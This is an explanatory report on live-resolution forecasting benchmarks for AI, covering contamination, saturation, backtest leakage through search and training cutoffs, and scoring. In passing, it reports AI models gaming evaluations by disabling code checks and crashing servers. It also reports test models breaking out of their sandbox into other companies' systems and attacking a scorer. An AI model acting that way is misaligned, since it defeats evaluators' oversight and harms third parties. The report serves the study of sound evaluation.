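# Testing AI on events that have not happened yet: can live evaluations escape contamination and gaming?

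## Contamination, gaming and the idea of testing on the future

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Most benchmarks are fixed, which means the questions are published once and every later model answers the same ones. The organisers of a live-resolution benchmark instead ask AI systems about events that have not happened yet, such as an election or next month's inflation figure, store the answers, and score them once the events are over. Several research groups have built such tests since 2024, largely because they no longer trusted the fixed ones.

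### How a fixed test wears out

Contamination means that test questions or answers reach a model before scoring, through its training data or through tools such as a web browser. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It is a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories that became a standard measure of coding ability after 2024. A model gets a bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company, which had put the set together, stopped reporting scores on it. Its researchers used GPT-5 to question three other models over 15 turns about each task, looking for signs that they had memorized it. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description,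 for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

The audit proves exposure but does not measure how much of any model's score came from it. However, GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is hard to explain without exposure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

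A test can also stop being useful even if nobody has seen the answers. It is saturated when the leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its expected uncertainty to get R, then calculated an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that uncertainty. If the best model gets 90% right on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 88%, the index is about 0.96, and 0.9 or above counts as very high saturation.

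By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count depends a good deal on how the formula estimates noise. It uses the square root of the number of questions where an ordinary standard error uses the number itself, which makes the noise look larger. When the researchers switched to the ordinary version, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Benchmarks with hidden questions had saturated about as much as public ones, a result that bears more directly on live testing. The sample included only four hidden benchmarks, so this is only weak evidence.

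Gaming means raising a test score without getting better at what the test should measure. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that Berkeley researchers built a program that exploited flaws in eight benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. This shows that the benchmarks can be exploited, but not that the models on the leaderboards have exploited them. Evaluators at the US standards agency NIST did find models gaming tests. Some crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and others switched off checks inside the code. Developers can game a test too. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the published results for the company's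 Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit"; according to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### The answer, the question and its form

"Contamination" is a loose term, because an answer, a question and the form of a question can each leak separately.

A leaked answer is the clearest case. The answer may be in the training data, as with the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, or a model may look it up during the test, as models in NIST's evaluations did when they found walkthroughs on the internet. An answer may also leak through the passage of time, as Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination*. If an event took place before a model's training cutoff (the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing), the model may already know what happened, even if the question is new and matches no sentence in the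 training data.

Test questions can leak without their answers. *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, assigns one level to models that have seen only the test inputs and another to models that have also seen the correct answers. A developer who has only the questions can still gain an advantage by working out the answers or training a model on similar practice material.

The form of a question is the hardest thing to keep secret. Models that score well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. As Angulo and colleagues put it, "the item is new, but the template is not". In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves and trained the open model Olmo 3 on exact and reworded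 copies of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on.

Accuracy stayed flat on a separate test of detective puzzles, which suggests that Olmo 3 had learned patterns specific to one benchmark rather than how to reason in general. The comparison is weak, though, because the model was scoring close to chance on the detective puzzles to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated that about four in 10,000 items in real training data are reworded copies of test questions. Training on data with that share of copies still raised scores on the unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

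### Publish, collect, wait, resolve, score

Questions about the future avoid leaked answers because the answers don't exist yet. A question from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate the five steps of the procedure: will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10% by a certain date?

The organisers publish the question and the source that will settle it, in this case a database of political conflict called ACLED. They then collect and store a forecast from every participant. Under ForecastBench's 2024 rules, teams running AI models received the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which left them little time to game the test. The time between a forecast and the settling of its question is called the horizon, and ForecastBench used eight horizons for questions of this type, from seven days to ten years. When the date arrives, the organisers look up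 what happened and declare the outcome under criteria they wrote in advance, a step forecasters call resolution. Finally, they score the forecasts.

Researchers who don't want to wait for events to happen can use backtesting, where they ask a model about past events and try to hide the outcomes from it. *FutureX* (2025) gives the usual objection, that search results about a past event contain traces of what happened afterwards. Rolling coding benchmarks are a different compromise, because their organisers keep adding newly published problems, but the solutions already exist or a computer can work them out.

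The method is older than the AI models that could take part in it. Scientists who study protein structure have run a contest called CASP every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. Teams submit predicted shapes, and assessors compare them with the measured ones. CASP is a blind test but not quite a live-resolution benchmark as this report uses the term, because a laboratory may already know the answer when teams make their predictions.

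Human forecasting tournaments are the closer precedent. Starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, is also one of the people behind ForecastBench. The tournament popularised the word "superforecaster" for someone with an exceptional record in such contests.

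### Scoring a probability

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, argue against asking for yes-or-no answers and counting the correct ones, because future events are partly random. Someone who thought an event 51% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely would both say yes, and both would get full marks if it happened, despite their very different estimates. So most live benchmarks ask for a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely the event is.

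The usual way to grade one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so the 70% forecast does 0.16 better if the event happens and 0.24 worse if it doesn't.

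The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the event happens, and −ln 0.3, about 1.20, if it does not. Again, lower is better, though some authors flip the sign. The two measures differ most when a forecaster says 100% and is wrong, which gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score. Both are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

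A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a 70% forecast should miss three times in ten. Over many questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, which is the base rate, the frequency of events of a given kind. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An AI system therefore has to score better than a constant base-rate forecast before its score is good evidence of insight into particular events.

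### Four live benchmarks and what people claim for them

The Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench in 2024. The benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates others from templates and regularly updated data series. It compares models with superforecasters and the general public, and now reports results on a scale from 0 to 100 called the Brier Index, where an uninformed guess scores 50.

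The forecasting platform Metaculus runs *FutureEval* (2026), which gives major AI models a fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. It also holds tournaments, with $175,000 in prizes a year, for forecasting programs that outside developers build. Professional forecasters answer a subset of the tournament questions for comparison.

Prophet Arena, from researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its events from live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. Every model receives the same news and market prices, so that differences in score reflect how well models use the information rather than how well they search for it.

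FutureX, built by ByteDance and three universities, is designed for agents that do their own searching. Its original version drew questions from 195 websites. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), by March 2026 it ran in weekly rounds with four levels of difficulty, and the hardest level made up 40% of the overall score. Unlike the other three benchmarks, FutureX requires an answer rather than a probability.

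The builders of these tests describe them with unusual confidence. Karger and colleagues write that outcomes cannot leak into training data "by construction", and *FutureX* uses the phrase "contamination-impossible by design". The research organisation Epoch AI, which republishes ForecastBench results, sees "no risk of training contamination". Haifeng Xu, who leads the Prophet Arena team, said in an article from the University of Chicago, "You can't memorize tomorrow's news, because it hasn't happened yet." The same article quotes Boris Power, head of applied research at OpenAI, calling Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked and will stay relevant for decades".

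Xu's argument is sound, but it concerns only the answers to live questions, so it doesn't fully support Power's conclusion. The questions themselves are often public on a market before any model sees them, and their form is known. Anyone can look up years of protest counts for Niger and train a model on thousands of questions built to the same template. Perhaps that is only what a good forecaster would do, but it might equally produce a system that predicts monthly counts well and is no use for predicting whether a ceasefire will hold.

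The claim that a benchmark "can't be hacked" also covers its scorer, which isn't protected by the lack of an answer. Angulo and colleagues discuss an incident of July 2026 in which models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their closed environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack had targeted the scoring system. A live benchmark has no answer key to steal on the day of the forecast, but its scorer relies on websites, databases and human decisions about what happened.

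"Relevant for decades" is a prediction that scores will not saturate for that long, and there is even less evidence for it. The maximum score on a mathematics test is known to be 100%, but some uncertainty about the future remains however good the forecaster is, and nobody knows how low an average Brier score the best possible forecaster could reach.

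## What an unresolved outcome rules out, and how backtesting lets answers leak

A live benchmark prevents its answers from leaking if the organisers hold a time-stamped copy of each forecast before the outcome is determined, and if nobody can change the forecast, the question or the scoring rules afterwards.

The time stamp stops participants from submitting a forecast after the news has broken and passing it off as an early one. The undetermined outcome matters most, because an answer that does not yet exist cannot reach the model by any route, including training data, web pages, search rankings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation). The ban on later changes constrains people more than models. Without it, a team could run its system ten times and publish the luckiest run, or an organiser could quietly drop the questions that made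 a favoured model look bad.

An unresolved outcome will be missing from a model's training data whatever the training cutoff, even if the model finished training on the morning of the test or its developer misstated the cutoff by a year.

*EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, runs its models at 11:30 each day and locks their forecasts before the market's deadline. The operators keep every forecast with a snapshot of its inputs and a log of revisions, so that anyone can recompute a published number. They also keep old versions of the configuration file, because they consider any change to it a change to the benchmark.

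"Undetermined" is a stricter condition than "unpublished". A company's quarterly revenue is fixed on the last day of the quarter, but the public may not learn it for weeks. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on predicting such figures, and *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also counts an outcome that is settled but not yet public as a fair target. Such a test, like the protein contest CASP, is sound only while the outcome stays secret.

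Backtesting spares researchers the wait for events to resolve by using a pretend forecast date. For example, they run the model in 2026 and tell it to answer as of 2024. Liu and colleagues classify events using two dates, the model's training cutoff and the day of the test. If an event ended before the cutoff, its outcome may be in the training data. If the forecast date falls after the cutoff but the event ended before the test, the outcome should be missing from the training data, but it is probably on the web. The outcome is guaranteed to be absent from both only if the event is still unresolved on the day of the test.

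### Deducing the answer from the question

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe three ways in which backtests leak, and one of them needs neither memory nor a search engine. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so by 2025 the question had an answer and looked fit for a backtest. But she would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows that it is 2025, and that the question already has an answer, can work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about the queen's health. (The question has since become usable, because by the end of 2026 either answer could have been confirmed.)

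Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had built one dataset from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of those questions had resolved early. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could only be in the set if the answer was yes. In a second dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

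Even these small shares can matter, because the differences between forecasters' scores are also small. If a forecaster would otherwise score 0.2 on every question, leaked answers that let it score a perfect 0 on 3.8% of them lower its average Brier score by 0.0076. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater had matched superforecasters on old ForecastBench questions, where the gap between the two was 0.0034.

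Writing the questions afterwards also skews which questions get asked. Newspapers report what happened and seldom mention what didn't, so questions generated from news articles lean towards events that took place, often with details that hint at the answer. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right. Other reasonable questions never get written. If a company shuts down early in 2025, the press stops writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, although that would have been an ordinary question in 2024.

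Evaluators can solve the early-resolution problem by keeping only questions where every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test, though this excludes many long-running questions. There is no equally simple rule for judging whether someone would have asked a question in advance.

### What a model remembers, and when its memory ends

Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to separate training data from test data, and Paleka and colleagues argue that researchers rely on them too heavily. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training, while people's ratings of the model's answers, collected later, may introduce traces of newer events. System prompts can also reveal newer events. One for Claude, whose cutoff was November 2024, reportedly told the model that Donald Trump had taken office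 in January 2025.

Paleka and colleagues' most suggestive example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the meeting's correct date, 15 November, although the meeting was not officially announced until 8 November. They do not call this proof, because a November visit was already under discussion in October and the model may have guessed the day.

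Even careful researchers can have trouble determining a model's cutoff. Alur and colleagues list the cutoff for o3, the OpenAI model behind their forecaster, as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates come before their test questions, so the discrepancy probably didn't affect their results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes another system tested on past ForecastBench questions, calls the advertised cutoffs "a selection criterion, not proof" that a model has seen nothing later.

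A model's release date is a safer boundary than its training cutoff, since fixed weights can't contain news from after their release. But using it excludes questions from the months between cutoff and release, which are often the only recent ones available.

Asking the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) distinguishes surface compliance from real ignorance, because a model may leave later facts out of its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. Reasoning that omits those facts is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is free of leakage, so the study measures leakage by Brier scores instead.

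Models appear to do better when they can rely on memory. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, found that models predicting stock trends did 147% better, in relative terms, on data from before their cutoffs than on newer data. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4, without any search tool, answered 69.2% of 120 resolved questions correctly. When they dropped the questions that had opened before its August 2025 cutoff, accuracy fell to 52.7%.

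These gaps are not a reliable measure of the size of the leak, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Training data that ends in March covers a good deal of February's politics and none of November's, so a model trained on it will forecast April better than December even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. An auditor using the ordinary before-and-after check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized outcomes.

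### Measuring the leak and correcting the score

More forecasts and outcomes would not help the auditor separate skill from memory. Suppose a model's average Brier score on old questions is 0.10. That might reflect forecasting skill alone, or the model might have scored 0.20 without its memory of what happened. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish the two cases. Without outside information, the model's score without memory could lie anywhere between the measured score and the worst possible one.

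They also work out how memory inflates a score, under the assumption that it pulls a forecast part of the way towards the truth. Let *h* be the forecast the model would honestly have made, *o* the outcome and *w* the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The leaky forecast is

*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*

Its distance from the outcome is (1 − *w*)(*h* − *o*), so its Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest one, and the model saves

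*w*(2 − *w*)(*h* − *o*)²

An honest forecast of 40% for an event that then happens scores 0.36. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of what it was. Even a vague recollection is enough to distort a backtest. The distortion is largest for surprising outcomes, where (*h* − *o*)² is large, and these are the questions on which a good forecaster would hope to stand out.

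Zhang and Stadie propose two kinds of outside reference. The first is the training cutoff, if it is known. Performance without leakage should change gradually across that date, so a sudden jump there points to memory. The second is another model whose training data can't contain the outcomes but whose knowledge goes stale at the same rate. If comparison with either reference yields an estimate of the average inflation, adding it to the measured Brier score gives a leakage-adjusted score.

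To check the methods, they planted a leak by training two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, with one difference. One copy's documents stated how past forecasting questions had turned out, and the other's had those outcomes removed. On questions with no planted documents, the two copies scored alike. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01, and with 64 it improved by 0.063. The jump method detected the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had learned a general bias towards "no", which hurt its later forecasts and made the jump look bigger. I would trust the method more to find a leak than to measure it exactly.

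The results on real models were mostly negative. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other companies. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made live for ForecastBench, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. The negative results can't rule out leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, and such leaks could still be much larger than the gap between a system and the superforecasters, which may be 0.003. The jump method also needs a documented cutoff accurate to within about a month, so it relies on developers' dates, which live testing doesn't need.

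### What a date filter lets through

A forecaster with no news is at a severe disadvantage, so most backtests include a search engine restricted to pages from before the pretend forecast date. Paleka and colleagues show how later information still gets through. Sites update pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments show current material, and search engines often have no reliable record of when a page first appeared. The ranking also leaks information, because a search engine trained on data from later events uses it to rank older pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

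Those cases were hand-picked. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. For 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, they had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries each. They ran the queries through Google, using its "before:" filter, and DuckDuckGo, using its date filter, with both set to the day the question opened. Google returned roughly 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo returned slightly fewer, and gave usable results for 389 of the questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer), with 3 for a major clue.

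On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had at least one page that gave away the answer itself. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These figures are for a set of about 100 pages, and a system that opened only five of them would encounter fewer leaks. About a third of the pages on either engine contained some information from after the cutoff date. The share was above 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 but about 27% for those from 2025, presumably because the newer pages had had less time to change. As a check, two people graded 134 pages by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs exactly 76% of the time (counting grades 0 and 1 as the same). Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

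For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023, and an otherwise harmless 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer through what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so there was almost certainly none by 2024.

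El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.242 when it read only leak-free pages. When it read only pages with major or direct leaks, about five per question, the score was 0.108 (the paper's summary says 0.10). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from the leaks. But the researchers had chosen questions for which Google returned at least one page with the answer, and had separated the leaky pages from the rest, so the experiment shows how far leaks can move a score, not how inflated a typical published backtest is. The model also graded the pages itself, so it may have misread some of them the same way when grading and forecasting.

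### Frozen archives, masks and judges

One fix is to have the model search a saved set of articles instead of the live web. Chi and colleagues collected 14,141 dated articles for their 345 questions, and their software hides every article dated on or after the simulated forecast date. Anyone can rerun the test later with the same evidence. But the test is less realistic, because the forecaster can find only what someone chose to save, and the model still has whatever it learned in training. The search may also still draw on later information, even when the pages are saved. El Lahib and colleagues point out that Bench to the Future returns only stored pages but ranks them with today's Google. Paleka and colleagues suggest using plain keyword matching or older search models instead, but concede that the results may be much worse.

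*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) takes a middle approach, using a news archive that its builders collect independently of the questions. They can write questions for any past date the archive covers, and nobody chose the articles with an outcome in mind. Web pages outside the archive still have to pass a date check.

OracleProto, a framework from Ma and colleagues, lets models search the open web but filters the results. It accepts a question for a given model only if the model's cutoff comes before the forecast date. The evaluator restricts the search to the day before resolution or earlier, and a second model then removes results that contain later information. This second model receives each result's title, address, date and excerpt but never the question or the answer, so it can't favour evidence that supports the correct answer.

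Four models answered the same 300 questions under three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored between 41 and 45 without search, between 56 and 61 with search that was both date-restricted and filtered, and 72 or 73 with the date restriction alone. Removing the filter therefore raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points, more than the 11.0 points separating the best and worst of all 27 model configurations in the main test. Two teams that filtered differently could easily rank the same models in opposite orders. Not all of the extra points came from leaks, because the filter kept only 40 to 43% of the search results and threw out legitimate material such as schedules of coming events.

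Some leaks also got through the filter. A stronger model checked 10,000 filtered results and flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 unflagged results. That rate is low, but a forecaster reads several results per question. Four searches with five results each return 20 results, and the filter keeps about 40% of them, or eight. If leaks were spread evenly, about one forecast in ten would include a leaky result. Dates can also be wrong by a crucial day. In one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race carried the last permitted date.

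By contrast, the filter in Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, receives the question and the known answer along with each page. Knowing the answer helps it catch pages that no date check can, such as a Yahoo Finance table at a fixed address that extends to whatever day the reader asks for. On 61 old FutureX questions, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* objects that what the forecaster sees can then depend on the outcome. For example, the filter may remove a sound pre-match article that strongly favours Coventry if Coventry won, but would keep it if Coventry lost. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can block early articles that hint at the right answer, which would make good forecasters look worse than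 they are.

Another approach is to let the system search and check for leaks afterwards. Alur and colleagues had a language model judge whether each search result, along with any passages the forecaster cited, revealed later events. They then checked 502 cases by hand and found that the judge had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 (more than a third of the total) and raised 65 false alarms. They stress that results the judge passes are nearly always clean, but this is mainly because leaks were rare to begin with.

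From these figures they estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked. Removing everything the judge flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. They call the second version a worst case, although it doesn't correct for leaks the judge missed or for questions with fewer than five flags. I find the result reassuring about this system, but it doesn't carry over to others. When Alur and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b into the same pipeline, it got the best score of any model they tried on their prediction-market questions, but after looking more closely they called the score "a mirage" because 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

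Judges can also flag leaks where there are none. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, one model flagged a page as a leak from June 2025, though it only described typical June weather. A second model caught the error, but no person checked the second model's verdicts.

### Whether replayed scores match live ones

These repairs all aim to make a replayed test give the result a live one would have given. Liu and colleagues compared the two directly for financial forecasts in China, the US and Hong Kong. They tried ordinary search, search with checks on the date and version of each page, and the same checks plus a filtering model. Stronger controls brought backtest scores closer to live scores, as one would expect if leaks had been inflating them. The scores still differed, though, and the live questions covered different weeks from the replayed ones, so a change in the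 markets could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

Chai and colleagues report that scores under their filter correlate strongly with scores on the live FutureX leaderboard. The correlation is good evidence that replay ranks systems in roughly the right order, but little evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, since every replayed score could be too high by the same amount. They also used replayed questions to help develop a forecasting system and entered it in FutureX, where by 17 June 2026 it was first on the live eight-week leaderboard. In that case at least, improvements made on past events carried over to new ones.

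The live check in the AIA Forecaster study was smaller. On 64 prediction markets that were open when the system answered and had closed by late August 2025, its Brier score was 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price. The system had trailed the market in the backtest on market questions, so there is no sign that leaks had inflated its backtest score. But with only 64 questions, Alur and colleagues could not distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's, and moderate inflation could go unnoticed.

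Backtests with good controls therefore seem useful for choosing between versions of a system during development. The case for relying on their absolute scores or on small gaps between leading systems is much weaker. A more convincing check would be to store a system's live forecasts, backtest the same system on the same questions after they resolve, and compare the two sets of answers.

### Look-ahead leakage in updated benchmarks

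Tan and colleagues argue that a benchmark isn't safe just because it is "living", meaning that its organisers keep adding new test data. New data keeps models from relying on memorized answers, but many living benchmarks also supply background news, and an automated search for that news can return misdated articles or summaries written after the event. This problem, called look-ahead leakage, can occur however new the question is.

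Their own benchmark, LEAF, covers prediction markets, stocks, commodities, electricity and weather. One model searches for news about each target, and two others independently check whether each reported event is genuine and when it became public. An event stays in only if both agree. To test the procedure, 47 specialists in fields such as finance and meteorology examined 500 cases. The cross-check reduced the number containing future information from 43 (8.6%) to 8 (1.6%). Tan and colleagues consider most of the remaining leaks negligible, because five of the eight were off by only one day. But LEAF's shorter forecasts cover only three days, so one day is a third of the forecast period.

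The audit supports their warning about benchmarks built like LEAF. Its builders assemble the questions and the news after the outcomes are known, and in one validation experiment they used the actual price movements to select which news to show the models. LEAF is therefore a backtest, however recent its material, and it depends on training cutoffs and date checks like other backtests.

The warning does not apply to a benchmark that stores its forecasts before the event. Tan and colleagues list ForecastBench among the living benchmarks, but in its official rounds the models answer before the questions resolve, so no page they retrieve can contain the result. Reusing the questions after they resolve removes that protection. Alur and colleagues needed a leak judge when they gave ForecastBench's July 2024 questions to the AIA Forecaster after the outcomes were known.

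## Where the questions come from and what they leave out

Recording a forecast before the event ensures that the model can't have seen the answer, but organisers still have to choose which events to ask about. They can't draw a random sample, because nobody can list everything that might happen next year. They use the questions available to them, and those questions determine what kind of forecasting a score measures.

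### How four benchmarks get their questions

ForecastBench's software updates a bank of open questions every night. In the original version, which Karger and colleagues described in 2024, it collected market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the research organisation RAND's forecasting site. It favoured questions that people traded heavily, because these tend to be better written. It generated dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five sources: the conflict database ACLED, the economic statistics collections FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then sorted the questions by topic and removed the poor ones.

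The resulting bank was very lopsided. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions, while FRED supplied 166 and the RAND site only 18. A simple random draw would have produced a benchmark that was half about counts of protests, riots and battles. Karger and colleagues avoided this by aiming to draw the same number of questions from each source, and then spreading the draw evenly over topics within each source. (The RAND site can't have supplied a full share, since an equal split of the market questions would have needed about 60 from it.)

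The software drew 1,000 questions every two weeks. According to a conference presentation by Karger and colleagues, 500 were single questions and 500 were pairs, with each group split evenly between market and dataset questions. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. It also had to answer every dataset question at eight time horizons. A full round therefore required 11,250 probabilities, 8,000 of them for pairs of dataset questions.

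The rounds have since become simpler. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described the October 2025 version as having 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, apparently without the pairs. The organisers score the two types separately and average the results, so each counts for half. If the five datasets still contribute equally, conflict counts now make up about a tenth of the overall score.

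The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed the same sources in July 2026 and announced three changes for the autumn: a new round of superforecaster predictions, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. A quantile question asks for a value rather than a probability. For example, it might ask for the rate that next month's inflation has a 95% chance of staying below.

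Yang and colleagues add 20 prediction-market events a day to Prophet Arena, chosen for popularity, diversity and how often events of that kind recur. An event can contain many yes-or-no questions. For example, "Which individuals will President Trump officially meet in 2025?" has one question about Emmanuel Macron and others about other people. For their 2025 study, they kept only events that had resolved before 11 October 2025 and dropped forecasts made too close to resolution. That left 1,367 events with 72,136 questions, or about 53 per event.

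FutureX started from websites rather than markets. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, FutureX's weekly rounds have four levels of difficulty, and harder levels count for more of the overall score. The easiest level (10%) has multiple-choice questions with a few options. The second (20%) has questions with several correct answers that require a wide search. The third (30%) has open-ended questions about quantities that move little, and the hardest (40%) has open-ended questions about quantities that move a lot.

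Metaculus relies more on human editors. Its staff write and curate the questions and "largely avoid entertainment questions", which it says make up most of the content on prediction markets. However, Metaculus said in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* that most questions in the spring 2026 tournament would come from the platform's regular feed, so that organisers could compare the programs with its human users. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) announced that it would combine questions from the main site with others written for the tournament. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week contest of about 60 questions that software creates and resolves from sources such as FRED, Google Trends and stock prices.

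The benchmarks share some question sources. ForecastBench takes questions from Metaculus, and both ForecastBench and MiniBench draw on FRED. If a system does well on two of these benchmarks, the second result is therefore somewhat weaker confirmation than it looks.

### What drops out along the way

A market question has to interest the people who use the platform. Filtering by trading volume removes badly worded questions, but it also removes well-worded ones that few people want to bet on, such as whether a provincial water authority will default. Templates can cover such unpopular subjects, but only if someone maintains a data series on them. Some other live benchmarks start from the news. DailyOracle, which Chai and colleagues list among them, generates questions from each day's articles. Writing such questions before the outcome avoids the bias towards things that happened, but still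 misses whatever journalists aren't covering.

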